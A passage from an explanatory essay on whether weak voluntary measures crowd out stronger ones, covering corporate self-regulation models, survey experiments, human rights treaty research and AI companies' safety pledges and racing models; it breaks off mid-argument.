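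The campaigners now have 4 instead of 3, so they have lost nothing by stopping. The same holds for other numbers, because the companies must offer more than the campaign would have gained in order to stop it. The companies benefit too, or they would have waited for the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore saw this kind of preemption as generally good for both sides. They also found that toxic emissions fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid regulation.

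But the law may also affect people who don't pay for the campaign. In the table, each measure is worth twice as much to the rest of the public as to the campaigners.

| Voluntary measure | Campaigners' response | Campaigners' gain | Rest of the public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Campaign | 3 | 20 |
| Worth 4, and they know it | Stop | 4 | 8 |
| Worth 1, but they think it is worth 4 | Stop | 1 | 2 |
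| Worth 1, and they know it | Campaign | 3 | 20 |

In the second row, the campaigners gain 1 by stopping and everyone else loses 12. If the law would have cost the companies at least 11 more than their voluntary measure, stopping was best for society. Otherwise society is worse off, even though the measure did everything the companies promised. In *Voluntary Regulation*, Inaraja Vera (2025) sensibly separates the question of how well voluntary rules perform from the question of whether they discourage mandatory ones.

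The third row adds false assurance. The campaigners overrate the measure, so they give up a campaign that would have left them better off, and the rest of the public loses even more.

A voluntary measure does no harm of this kind if nobody would have campaigned for the law without it. If the law had only an even chance of passing, a campaign would be worth 5 on average and still cost 7. Nobody would campaign, so even a voluntary measure worth 1 would be a gain. Critics who compare a weak agreement with the treaty they would have preferred often ignore how likely governments were to accept that treaty.

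### Self-regulation as a way to delay

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add a regulator who can impose a rule at any time, though the company can regulate itself first. Both prefer self-regulation, because an official rule brings paperwork for the company and administrative costs for the regulator. But the regulator will wait if it expects the company to act soon, and the company won't act if it expects the regulator to wait. In equilibrium, each acts at an unpredictable time, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

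Suppose the regulation is worth 10 a year to the regulator, who would pay 2 a year to administer an official rule. Complying costs the company 4 a year, plus 2 for paperwork if the rule is official. Both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. The formulas in the 2015 version of Egorov and Harstad then give these yearly rates:

company regulates itself: 0.05 × (10 − 2)/2 = 0.2

regulator imposes a rule: 0.05 × 4/2 = 0.1

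On average, 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3, years pass before either the company or the regulator acts, and the regulator is the one to act in a third of cases. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would act at once.

This delay leaves the regulator no worse off, because the chance of avoiding the administrative costs exactly offsets the loss from waiting. The company gains because its expected costs are equivalent to paying 4 a year from the start instead of 6. Activists who want the regulation but don't pay to administer it lose about 14 per cent of its value because it comes later.

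The result reverses if no regulator is ready to act. Activists can then pressure the company only through a boycott, so self-regulation gives them something they could not otherwise have had. Agreements between great powers are closer to this case, because no world government can impose a treaty on those powers. A weak agreement replaces a stronger one only if the governments themselves might have accepted the stronger one.

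The exact rates are less reliable than the general point about delay. If the administrative cost doubles to 4 a year, the chance that the regulator acts first rises from 33 to 57 per cent, because the company exploits the regulator's reluctance and regulates itself more slowly. Egorov and Harstad call this result perverse. It depends on both sides timing their moves with a precision that real officials and managers probably lack.

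### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

Both models assume that people demand less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption on Americans using six possible environmental rules, including a ban on selling bluefin tuna and a requirement that every new car do at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Participants each gave their opinion on some of these rules, then gave it again after imagining that companies had taken a voluntary step.

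The researchers randomly varied whether all the companies in an industry took part or only half, and how much the companies did. In the deep version of the tuna programme, companies stopped fishing in 40 per cent of the waters where the tuna live, and in the shallow version 20 per cent. Car companies promised 50 miles per gallon in the deep version and 40 in the shallow one. Malhotra and colleagues chose 40 because it was close to the average that existing rules already required.

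The table shows how much support for government regulation changed, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover the first, second and third issues that each person considered.

| Group | All companies, deep | All companies, shallow | Half, deep | Half, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation group | −21 to −20 | −16 to −13 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −1 |
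| 1,722 signers of a climate petition | −19 to −17 | −13 to −10 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| 923 government officials | −12 to −11 | −10 to −7 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A separate sample of 1,708 adults from the general public also became less keen on regulation, especially when all companies joined. They did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes.

Another 608 officials considered programmes with different levels of participation. Their support for regulation fell by 1 to 4 points when half the companies joined, 4 to 5 when three-quarters did, 7 to 11 when 95 per cent did, and 12 to 16 when every company did. The fall was noticeably smaller when even a few companies stayed out. A 2017 draft by Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". The published article makes the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all of them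 joined.

Lower support for a ban isn't necessarily a mistake, because a ban has less left to achieve if fishing companies really leave 40 per cent of the waters alone. The small difference between the effects of shallow and deep programmes looks more like false assurance. Even among Audubon's supporters, who presumably know and care more than most people, the shallow programmes had roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the effect of the deep ones.

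The experiments may exaggerate what happens in politics. Participants had to assume that the companies would keep their word, and no rival campaign told them the promise was a sham. Only 9 per cent of the officials invited to the first study took part, and 6 per cent of those invited to the second. Most of those who took part worked in local government, which does not set national fuel standards. But asking people for their opinion twice doesn't seem to have caused the effect. In 2018 Malhotra and colleagues repeated the tuna and insecticide questions with about 4,000 new participants, some of whom gave their opinion only once, and got much the same results.

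If people judge treaties the same way, a shallow agreement that every major power signs would probably reduce demand for stronger measures more than a deep one that a rival refuses to join. This is worrying because negotiators often water down an agreement to get everyone to sign. But these experiments weren't about treaties, and voters may well trust a rival government less than they trust a fishing company.

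### When a company's example increases support for a law

Company announcements can also increase demand for stronger measures. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on public support for laws that would make a company's practice compulsory, such as sustainable forestry or keeping hens out of cages. An announcement might reduce support by persuading people that companies had dealt with the problem, or increase it by alerting them to a problem that needed a law. They found that announcements could increase support, though the effect depended on people's politics.

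Dana and Nadler's findings conflict less with those of Malhotra and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would require what companies had already chosen to do. When a large company gives up eggs from caged hens, it shows that doing so is affordable, which weakens one argument against requiring it of everyone. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than what companies had agreed to do, such as a ban on genetically modified foods when companies had agreed only to label them.

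The number of companies taking part could also matter. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* illustrates the research project with McDonald's and its eggs. One company's decision leaves the others free to carry on as before, and Malhotra and colleagues found little crowding out even when half an industry took part. A voluntary measure may therefore increase support for a law that extends it to everyone, while reducing support for a law that goes further.

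### Green nudges and the carbon tax

In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they were also offered a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forcing them. The nudge would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Economists expect a carbon tax to cut emissions far more than this nudge would.

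In the first experiment, 70 per cent of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy available. When they could also choose the nudge, only 55 per cent supported the tax, even though they could choose both. In another experiment, which described the tax as more painful, adding the nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent. Adding a nudge that enrolled employees in a pension plan did not change support for the tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies.

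Policymaking experience did little to stop the nudge from reducing support for the tax. The researchers surveyed 641 former students of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76 per cent among those who considered it first and 59 per cent among those who considered the nudge first. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax.

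In two of the comparisons, the effect was smaller, at about 9 points, and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Raimi (2022) reviews research on crowding out by climate measures and writes that such effects are often small and can be avoided.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found two ways to remove the effect. When people considered the nudge first, 60 per cent supported the tax. Support rose to 72 per cent when they learned that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and to 73 per cent when they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. About 80 per cent supported the nudge in every version. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Ho as saying that realistic expectations would let governments use nudges without undermining stronger policies.

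The first remedy worked by lowering people's opinion of the nudge, which suggests that false assurance was part of the problem. But the second worked without giving them any information about the nudge, and people who rated the nudge above the tax did not consistently show more crowding out. Many may have wanted to avoid paying the tax, and the nudge gave them a respectable way to do so. Explaining a weak agreement's limits should help people who overrate it, but it may not persuade those looking for an excuse to avoid a stronger one.

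### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Many scientists have worried that merely discussing it will weaken support for cutting emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, but crowding out is a better term because nobody has offered to bear part of the loss.

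In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues tested whether learning about particle injection made people in Germany less willing to act on emissions. More than 650 people could spend real money on carbon offsets, and those who had first learned about particle injection spent more than those who had not. The data suggested that the technology had frightened them, so they saw it as a reason to cut emissions.

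Raimi, Alexander Maki and colleagues got a less encouraging result in the United States in 2019. Participants who read that geoengineering could largely solve climate change worried less about it and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Describing geoengineering as a small part of the solution reduced this effect but did not remove it. Support for cutting emissions also fell when the text described geoengineering as disastrous, which reassurance does not easily explain.

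In 2022, Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline used a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to pay towards cutting emissions. The others kept paying even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers often turned it down when it would have left everyone better off, because they expected the others to stop paying.

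If the same happens with agreements, officials might reject a useful weak measure because they overestimate how much it will reassure the public. A game with small stakes is only modest evidence for this, especially because its players could see that the danger remained. That may be less clear to voters who read about a signing ceremony.

### How a weak measure can lead to a stronger one

Defenders of weak agreements often see them as stepping stones to stronger ones. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that set no limits for any pollutant but supported a network of monitoring stations, whose data showed how much pollution each country received from its neighbours. Six years later about twenty governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent.

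A weak text can also give legislators something to copy. Egorov and Harstad describe how activists boycotted Nestlé for years over its marketing of baby milk without getting credible voluntary action, though governments eventually stepped in. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a non-binding code on such marketing. About three-quarters of countries have since written at least part of it into law, although many of these laws leave out important parts.

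A company that has paid to cut its pollution has less reason to oppose a law requiring such cuts, and may even support one, because it would like its competitors to pay too. Egorov and Harstad cite a model by the economists Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists put pressure on individual companies to gain them as allies.

A weak measure can delay a stronger law and also prepare for it. In 1998 the European Commission accepted a promise from European carmakers to reduce the average emissions of new cars from about 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995 to 140 in 2008. The 2008 average was about 154. In 2009 the European Union passed a law that set a target of 130 for 2015, and the industry reached about 120 that year. These figures come from laboratory tests that increasingly understated emissions on the road, so the law achieved less than it seems.

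Critics can fairly say that the promise postponed the law by up to a decade. Defenders can reply that member states might not have accepted a strict law in 1998, and that the monitoring set up to check the promise exposed its failure. Both could be right, and they disagree mainly about how likely a law was in 1998.

### Telling the two paths apart

Survey experiments are better at detecting crowding out than at detecting stepping-stone effects. They record what people think within minutes of hearing about a weak measure, but the data, institutions and alliances that can help it lead to a stronger one take years to develop. A voluntary programme could reduce support for a law at first and still make one more likely ten years later.

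Histories that end in a strong treaty have the opposite weakness. In March 1985, governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer, but it required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it. They agreed to substantial cuts in 1987. The convention had set up further talks, which surely helped. But two months after the signing, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Alarm at the discovery might have produced a treaty quickly even without the convention.

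Better evidence would come from comparing places that adopted a weak measure with similar places that didn't, and seeing which adopted a strong one sooner. Selection effects could still bias the comparison, because governments that care about a problem are more likely to adopt both kinds of measure. Timing can also be evidence. If companies make their promise just as a law is about to pass, and legislators then drop the law, the promise probably crowded it out.

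Whether campaigners keep pressing for a stronger measure also matters. Pressure for a complete ban on nuclear tests fell after the partial ban of 1963, which is consistent with crowding out. The partial treaty probably led some supporters to leave the campaign. It is much less certain that it prevented a complete ban, because American and Soviet negotiators had already failed to agree on how many inspections one would need.

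An agreement's terms give some idea of whether it is more likely to lead to stronger measures or to reduce demand for them. Agreements that led to stronger measures often provided for regular meetings or shared data, which gave officials a reason to return to the problem and a way to show that the first measure had not solved it. An agreement without such provisions can still satisfy people who hear only that their governments have signed something.

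## Human rights treaties and the charge of window-dressing

A government that breaks a human rights treaty usually faces few consequences. If it broke a trade agreement, its partners could raise their own tariffs, but no government can deter torture abroad by threatening to torture its own citizens. The UN committees that oversee these treaties depend largely on reports that governments write about themselves, and cannot punish a government that sends none. Critics therefore suspect many signatories of window-dressing. Their suspicion is easier to test than similar claims about arms control, because well over a hundred countries have joined the main treaties and monitors have reported on their conduct for decades.

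### What Hathaway found

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) uses records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and the share of men in parliament in 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. Hathaway, an American law professor, scored each country on torture and fair trials by reading the US State Department's annual reports.

Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better scores than those that had not, but many of the worst abusers had ratified too. In *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), Hathaway reports that 47 per cent of the countries with the most recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, compared with 50 per cent of those with none. For the Convention against Torture, the figure was about 40 per cent in both groups. *Two Cheers for International Law*, her article for general readers, names Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and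 Turkey among the members of the torture convention with well-documented records of horrific abuse.

These figures show that governments often sign treaties and don't comply, but they don't show what the treaties changed. To estimate their effect, Hathaway calculated each country's expected score from its previous year's score, wealth, population, trade, foreign aid, level of democracy and wars. She then tested whether countries did better or worse than expected the longer they had belonged to a treaty.

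For the worldwide treaties, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions were the conventions against genocide and torture, whose members did worse than expected. Among the regional treaties, the American torture convention was associated with more torture, and the European Convention on Human Rights with trials that were less fair. Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better scores across all its members.

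The results were better for full democracies. Those that ratified had less genocide than expected, more women in parliament and, if they let individuals complain to a UN committee, better civil liberties. But they also had more torture than expected, and most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included slightly less democratic countries.

The two main results for the worldwide treaties are fragile. The genocide result was statistically significant only when Hathaway allowed for lasting differences between countries, and the torture result was significant only when she did not. If joining the torture convention had made governments torture more, the increase should have appeared when she compared each country with its own past. The torture result may instead reflect which countries chose to join.

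Hathaway was more careful than many people who cite her. She wrote that her findings "do not necessarily tell us that treaties lead to worse human rights practices", though she thought it too early to dismiss the possibility.

### How an empty signature could do harm

In Hathaway's explanation, a government that ratifies a treaty takes on a legal obligation and also tells others what it stands for. If outsiders can't easily check how the police treat prisoners, they may reward governments "for positions rather than effects". A company that wants to invest in a repressive country can point to the treaty when its shareholders object. The government then faces less pressure to change and may put off a reform it would otherwise have made.

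This credit depends on some governments keeping their word, since joining the torture convention would reassure nobody if every member tortured prisoners. Because some members do comply and outsiders struggle to tell which, the others get credit too. The worst abusers may have the most to gain, since they face the most pressure and have little reputation to lose.

The harm in this account comes from false assurance among donors, investors and campaigners, since the government knows what its police are doing. There is harm only if pressure from these groups would have achieved something. Hathaway accepted that ratification could also do good, by giving local activists a public promise to hold the government to, and that the good and bad effects might cancel out.

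If she is right, ratification should do less harm where outsiders can check what happens. She saw a hint of this among countries that accepted an optional part of the torture convention, which lets member governments complain about one another. These countries did not do significantly worse than expected. But no government had ever used the procedure, so fear of complaints can hardly explain much, and full democracies that accepted it had more torture than expected.

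### The dispute over whether treaties help

The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks criticised the study in 2003. They doubted that ratification was the right moment to look for an effect, because a government may change its conduct gradually, starting before it ratifies. They also distrusted the scores, since a country that lets in journalists and human rights groups may appear to become more abusive just because outsiders learn more. Finally, they questioned why anyone watching a government closely would give it credit for a signature.

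Hathaway had already considered whether better information could explain her results. While scoring the State Department's reports, she noticed that the department tended to be lenient towards a country in the year it ratified a treaty and shortly afterwards, which would make treaties look more effective. This is a reasonable answer for the first few years, but she counted every year since ratification, so closer scrutiny later on could still have affected her results.

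In 2005 the political scientist Eric Neumayer found that the benefits of ratifying human rights treaties usually depended on the country. Ratification was associated with better human rights practices in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens belonged to more international campaign groups. In harsh dictatorships with few such groups, it made no difference or was associated with more abuse.

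The same year, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui described a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments often ratified treaties as window-dressing and abuses sometimes got worse afterwards. Yet countries with stronger links to international campaign groups tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui attributed this to the growing legitimacy of human rights, to which the treaties had contributed. In *Justice Lost* (2007), they looked at the most repressive governments and found that the treaties did not reform them even after many years.

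In 2008, James Vreeland proposed an explanation for why dictatorships that torture more are also more likely to join the torture convention. Where a dictator allows several parties, more people openly oppose the government and more of them end up in its prisons. The parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as the government joining a treaty. This selection effect could produce Hathaway's result for torture even if the treaty did no harm.

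Beth Simmons gave the most influential positive account of human rights treaties in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argued that they work mainly through people inside a country, who can use them to put an issue on the agenda, go to court or organise protests. She expected the largest benefits in countries between stable democracies, where people have less need of a treaty, and harsh dictatorships, where they have little chance to use one. She found that ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture in these middle countries. To reduce the selection effect, she used factors such as legal tradition to predict which governments would ratify.

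Simmons's results only partly agree with Neumayer's, since he expected the benefits to keep growing as countries became more democratic. Some reviewers thought she had settled the debate. Simmons (2010) was more modest, writing after a symposium on her book that the participants' experience went far beyond its findings.

### Dictators who sign and stay in power

James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued in 2011 that some dictators join the torture convention to frighten their opponents. Joining makes it easier for a foreign court to prosecute a former ruler, so a dictator who joins and keeps torturing has more to lose by giving up power. Opponents should conclude that he will fight hard to stay. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that dictatorships that signed faced less opposition and lasted longer than those that did not.

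The threat of prosecution is real. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the convention in 1988, days before he lost a referendum on staying in power. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that Spain could seek his extradition for torture committed after the convention applied in all three countries, though Britain later sent him home because of his health.

If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, signing a treaty could do serious harm by helping a brutal government stay in power. But the harm would not come from false assurance, since the opposition understands the signal correctly and the foreign audience is irrelevant. The signal also requires a treaty with some force, because joining an agreement that could never lead to a prosecution would not show a dictator's resolve.

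Their evidence about survival in office could also mean that dictators who already expect to stay in power sign more readily because they have less reason to fear prosecution. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter found in 2013 that treaty commitments were associated with less repression under leaders who were secure in office and made no difference under insecure ones. This suggests that even leaders who expected to stay in power did not become more abusive after joining.

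### Whether monitors have become stricter

All these studies rely on scores drawn from monitors' reports. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that monitors have come to expect more of governments. They have more sources, look in more places and count more kinds of mistreatment. A beating in a police station that monitors would have ignored in 1980 may count as torture today. If Fariss is right, a country whose score has stayed the same has probably improved.

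Suppose country A joins the torture convention in 1990 and country B never does. Joining leads A to cut torture by a fifth. Meanwhile, monitors in both countries go from recording 40 per cent of cases to 80 per cent.

| Country and year | True cases | Share recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 1985, before joining | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| A in 2005, after joining | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| B in 1985 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
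| B in 2005 | 100 | 80% | 80 |

A researcher who pools these records finds 64 cases a year inside the treaty and an average of about 53 outside it, so membership seems to be associated with more torture. The true figures are 80 inside and 100 outside. If monitors had instead recorded only 50 per cent of cases after A joined, A would have had 40 recorded cases in both years, and the records would not have shown its improvement.

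Comparing A and B in the same year would give the right answer, because monitors are equally strict with both. Hathaway included a general time trend, which would remove some of the bias. But her measure of treaty membership also grew with every year since ratification, so it is difficult to separate a treaty's effect from that of stricter monitoring. Comparing countries in the same year would not help if monitors had become stricter mainly with treaty members.

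Nobody knows what share of abuses monitors record, so Fariss estimates how their standard has changed. He combines scores based on the annual reports, including Hathaway's torture scores, with records of mass killings. Researchers revise the records of killings as new evidence appears, so he treats the standard for those records as constant. If the annual reports become harsher while the records show fewer killings, his model estimates that the reports' standard has become stricter. After this correction, ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights.

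David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the data on killings drive this correction. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got the same improvement over time. When they gave the different kinds of abuse a more equal chance to influence the result, the improvement disappeared. This is a serious problem for conclusions about torture, because a government can stop massacring people and still torture prisoners. Fariss replied in 2019 that other versions of his model still showed an improvement.

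A 2023 study by Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park supports the idea that the reports have changed. It combined a computer analysis of human rights reports with an experiment on the people who turn them into scores. They found that the scorers had stayed consistent but the monitoring and reporting had shifted. This makes uncorrected scores hard to trust, though it doesn't confirm the size of Fariss's correction.

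Even if Fariss is right about the scores, his result doesn't prove that treaties help. Governments that are already becoming less abusive may be more willing to ratify, and when Lupu corrected for this, he found no clear effect on violent abuses. Fariss's work does more to weaken the claim that treaties do harm, because that claim depended on a correlation that changes direction depending on how researchers measure abuse.

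### Whether a signature earns any reward

Hathaway's explanation can also be tested directly by checking whether governments receive credit for joining treaties. In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2015) looked for such rewards after countries joined the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, the torture convention, or the optional parts of either that let individuals complain. They compared countries that joined with similar ones that had not, and followed them for about six years. They also controlled for each country's actual conduct, to separate rewards for signing from rewards for real improvement.

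They found almost no evidence that ratification brought more foreign aid. Of the 448 other versions of the analysis they tried, only 16 supported the idea. Officials in Norway and Germany, two generous donors that have ratified most human rights treaties, told them that aid did not depend on ratification. Similarly, when the US Congress limited aid for severe abusers in 1975, it asked for detailed reports on how each government behaved instead of relying on the treaties it had signed.

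The aid estimates don't rule out a modest reward. For three of the four commitments, countries received slightly over $1 more per person from a donor over the six years. That is about a sixth of the average amount, but the differences are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Trade agreements were the only exception. A country became about 2.5 percentage points more likely to sign one with an existing member after joining the treaty on civil and political rights, and the increase was about the same after accepting the complaints procedure on torture. But its trade did not increase. Investment treaties did not become more likely, and they became less likely after two of the commitments.

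Praise was just as scarce. Nielsen and Simmons searched 34,335 European Union press releases and found 16 that praised a country for joining a human rights treaty and 31 that criticised a country for breaking one. They found no praise for ratification in 3,625 daily briefings by the US State Department. Countries that joined did not receive more official visits from Europe or the United States, and Amnesty International did not publish fewer reports criticising them.

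The Amnesty result is the most direct test of Hathaway's idea, which requires outsiders to ease their pressure but not necessarily to reward a government for signing. Campaigners seem to have kept up their pressure as before. The European press releases suggest that ratification may even expose a government to more criticism, because diplomats can quote its own promise back to it.

These tests could still miss some of the credit that governments receive. Diplomats may reward a government privately or drop a private complaint. Governments may also have signed in the hope of rewards that never came, though it would be odd for them to repeat that mistake for decades. Nielsen and Simmons suspect that governments sign mostly for domestic reasons, as Vreeland had argued. If opposition parties accept a treaty in place of a law that would have protected prisoners, signing has crowded out a stronger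 measure, and foreign press releases would not show this.

An experiment could show whether news of a treaty satisfies people in this way or makes them demand more. Researchers have begun to run experiments on human rights agreements because records of past conduct leave so much in doubt. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* reviews these experiments.

There is strong evidence, especially for the most repressive governments, that governments can sign these treaties without changing their conduct. But nobody has established that signing makes abuse worse, and governments that sign have mostly not received the foreign rewards that were supposed to explain such harm.

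## Whether AI companies' safety pledges lead them to take more risk

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023. Like a government that breaks a human rights treaty, a company that breaks one usually faces few consequences. A company might build more dangerous systems because it trusts its own safeguards too much, or voters and legislators might leave it alone because it seems to be dealing with the danger. But competition for customers, investors and prestige could lead these companies to take the same risks even if they had promised nothing.

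### What the companies have promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could and couldn't do, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Companies went further in the pledges they made at and after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risk below those thresholds.

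The same companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not published one.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

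In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. That makes it a weak agreement, although auditors with real access could make it stronger in practice.

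### How far anyone has checked

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no questions to score 16 companies on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that they had kept the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

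A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. The companies hadn't promised to publish their security arrangements, and some have good reasons to keep them secret. High scores are ambiguous too, because a company might have done the same things without any commitment. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, so the scores may partly reflect which companies were already interested in safety. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give an "illusion" of action, but their scores can't show whether anyone has been misled.

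*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best one on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework requires.

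Auditors will have trouble deciding what to measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models on standard tests and found that many safety tests mostly tracked general ability. Scores on MT-Bench, a test then common in research on alignment (making models do what people want), had a 79 per cent correlation with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and report its higher score as progress on safety. The models in that study are now old, and some dangers do shrink as models become more capable, but a rising score on such a test would be a poor reason to relax precautions.

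### Whether safer methods mean less danger or more speed

Suppose the pledges do make AI development safer. Peltzman's drivers spent part of their added safety on speed, and AI companies might do the same. The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have studied how a breakthrough in safety methods could leave AI systems as risky as before, because companies would use it to push performance further. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) expresses the trade-off in one equation:

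s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the safety of a company's systems, A is how good its safety methods are, X is how much it spends on safety, and p is the performance, or power, of its systems. The exponent α describes how far extra spending helps, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If better methods raise A by 20 per cent and nothing else changes, safety rises by 20 per cent. If θ is 1, a 20 per cent increase in performance cancels the whole gain. If θ is 2, an increase of about 10 per cent is enough. The equation doesn't determine how much more performance the companies will choose, which depends on what they gain from it.

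*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which companies gain nothing from going faster than they need to win. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins the race. More safety lowers a company's score, and the highest score wins. Suppose one of two companies leads by 0.2 and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. The one behind drops safety altogether, and the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2 and still win. If a new method halves the amount by which safety lowers the score, the leader can raise its level to 0.4. It puts the whole improvement into safety, so the offset is zero.

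Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a result in between. Three companies divide their computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers the total hazard, summed over the whole race, by at least

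N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, 0.25 per cent. The prize is a share π of what is at stake, set at half, and κ, set at 0.075, is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning it. The sum is about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, none would fall behind a rival, and a reduction of only 0.25 per cent would justify a month's delay.

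| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive, and nobody speeds up | 50% | 63% |
| The same improvement, and the companies respond | 61% | 66% |
| The companies believe in the improvement, but it isn't real | 61% | about 77% |
| One company slows almost to a stop | 35% at the other two | 57% |
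| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Better safety methods still reduce the danger, because the companies offset only about a quarter of the safety gain by racing faster, and up to a third when the improvement is larger. In Evans's terms, the feedback factor f is between about −0.26 and −0.34.

The fourth row adds false assurance, which Gan doesn't consider. It assumes that the companies speed up their research as much as they would after a real improvement, but still use the old methods. The danger then rises by about 2 points. The improvement would need to be only about a fifth as good as the companies believed to prevent that rise. In this model, an empty pledge that fooled everyone would do harm, but much less than the race already does.

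Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because none of its promises changes anything in the formula. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety work. If an auditor's findings delayed a release, they would affect speed too. The percentages are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25 per cent, the common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent.

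### The argument that safety postpones failure

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a much stronger case against safety measures in *AI Safety*. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, postponing the first serious failure until AI is more powerful.

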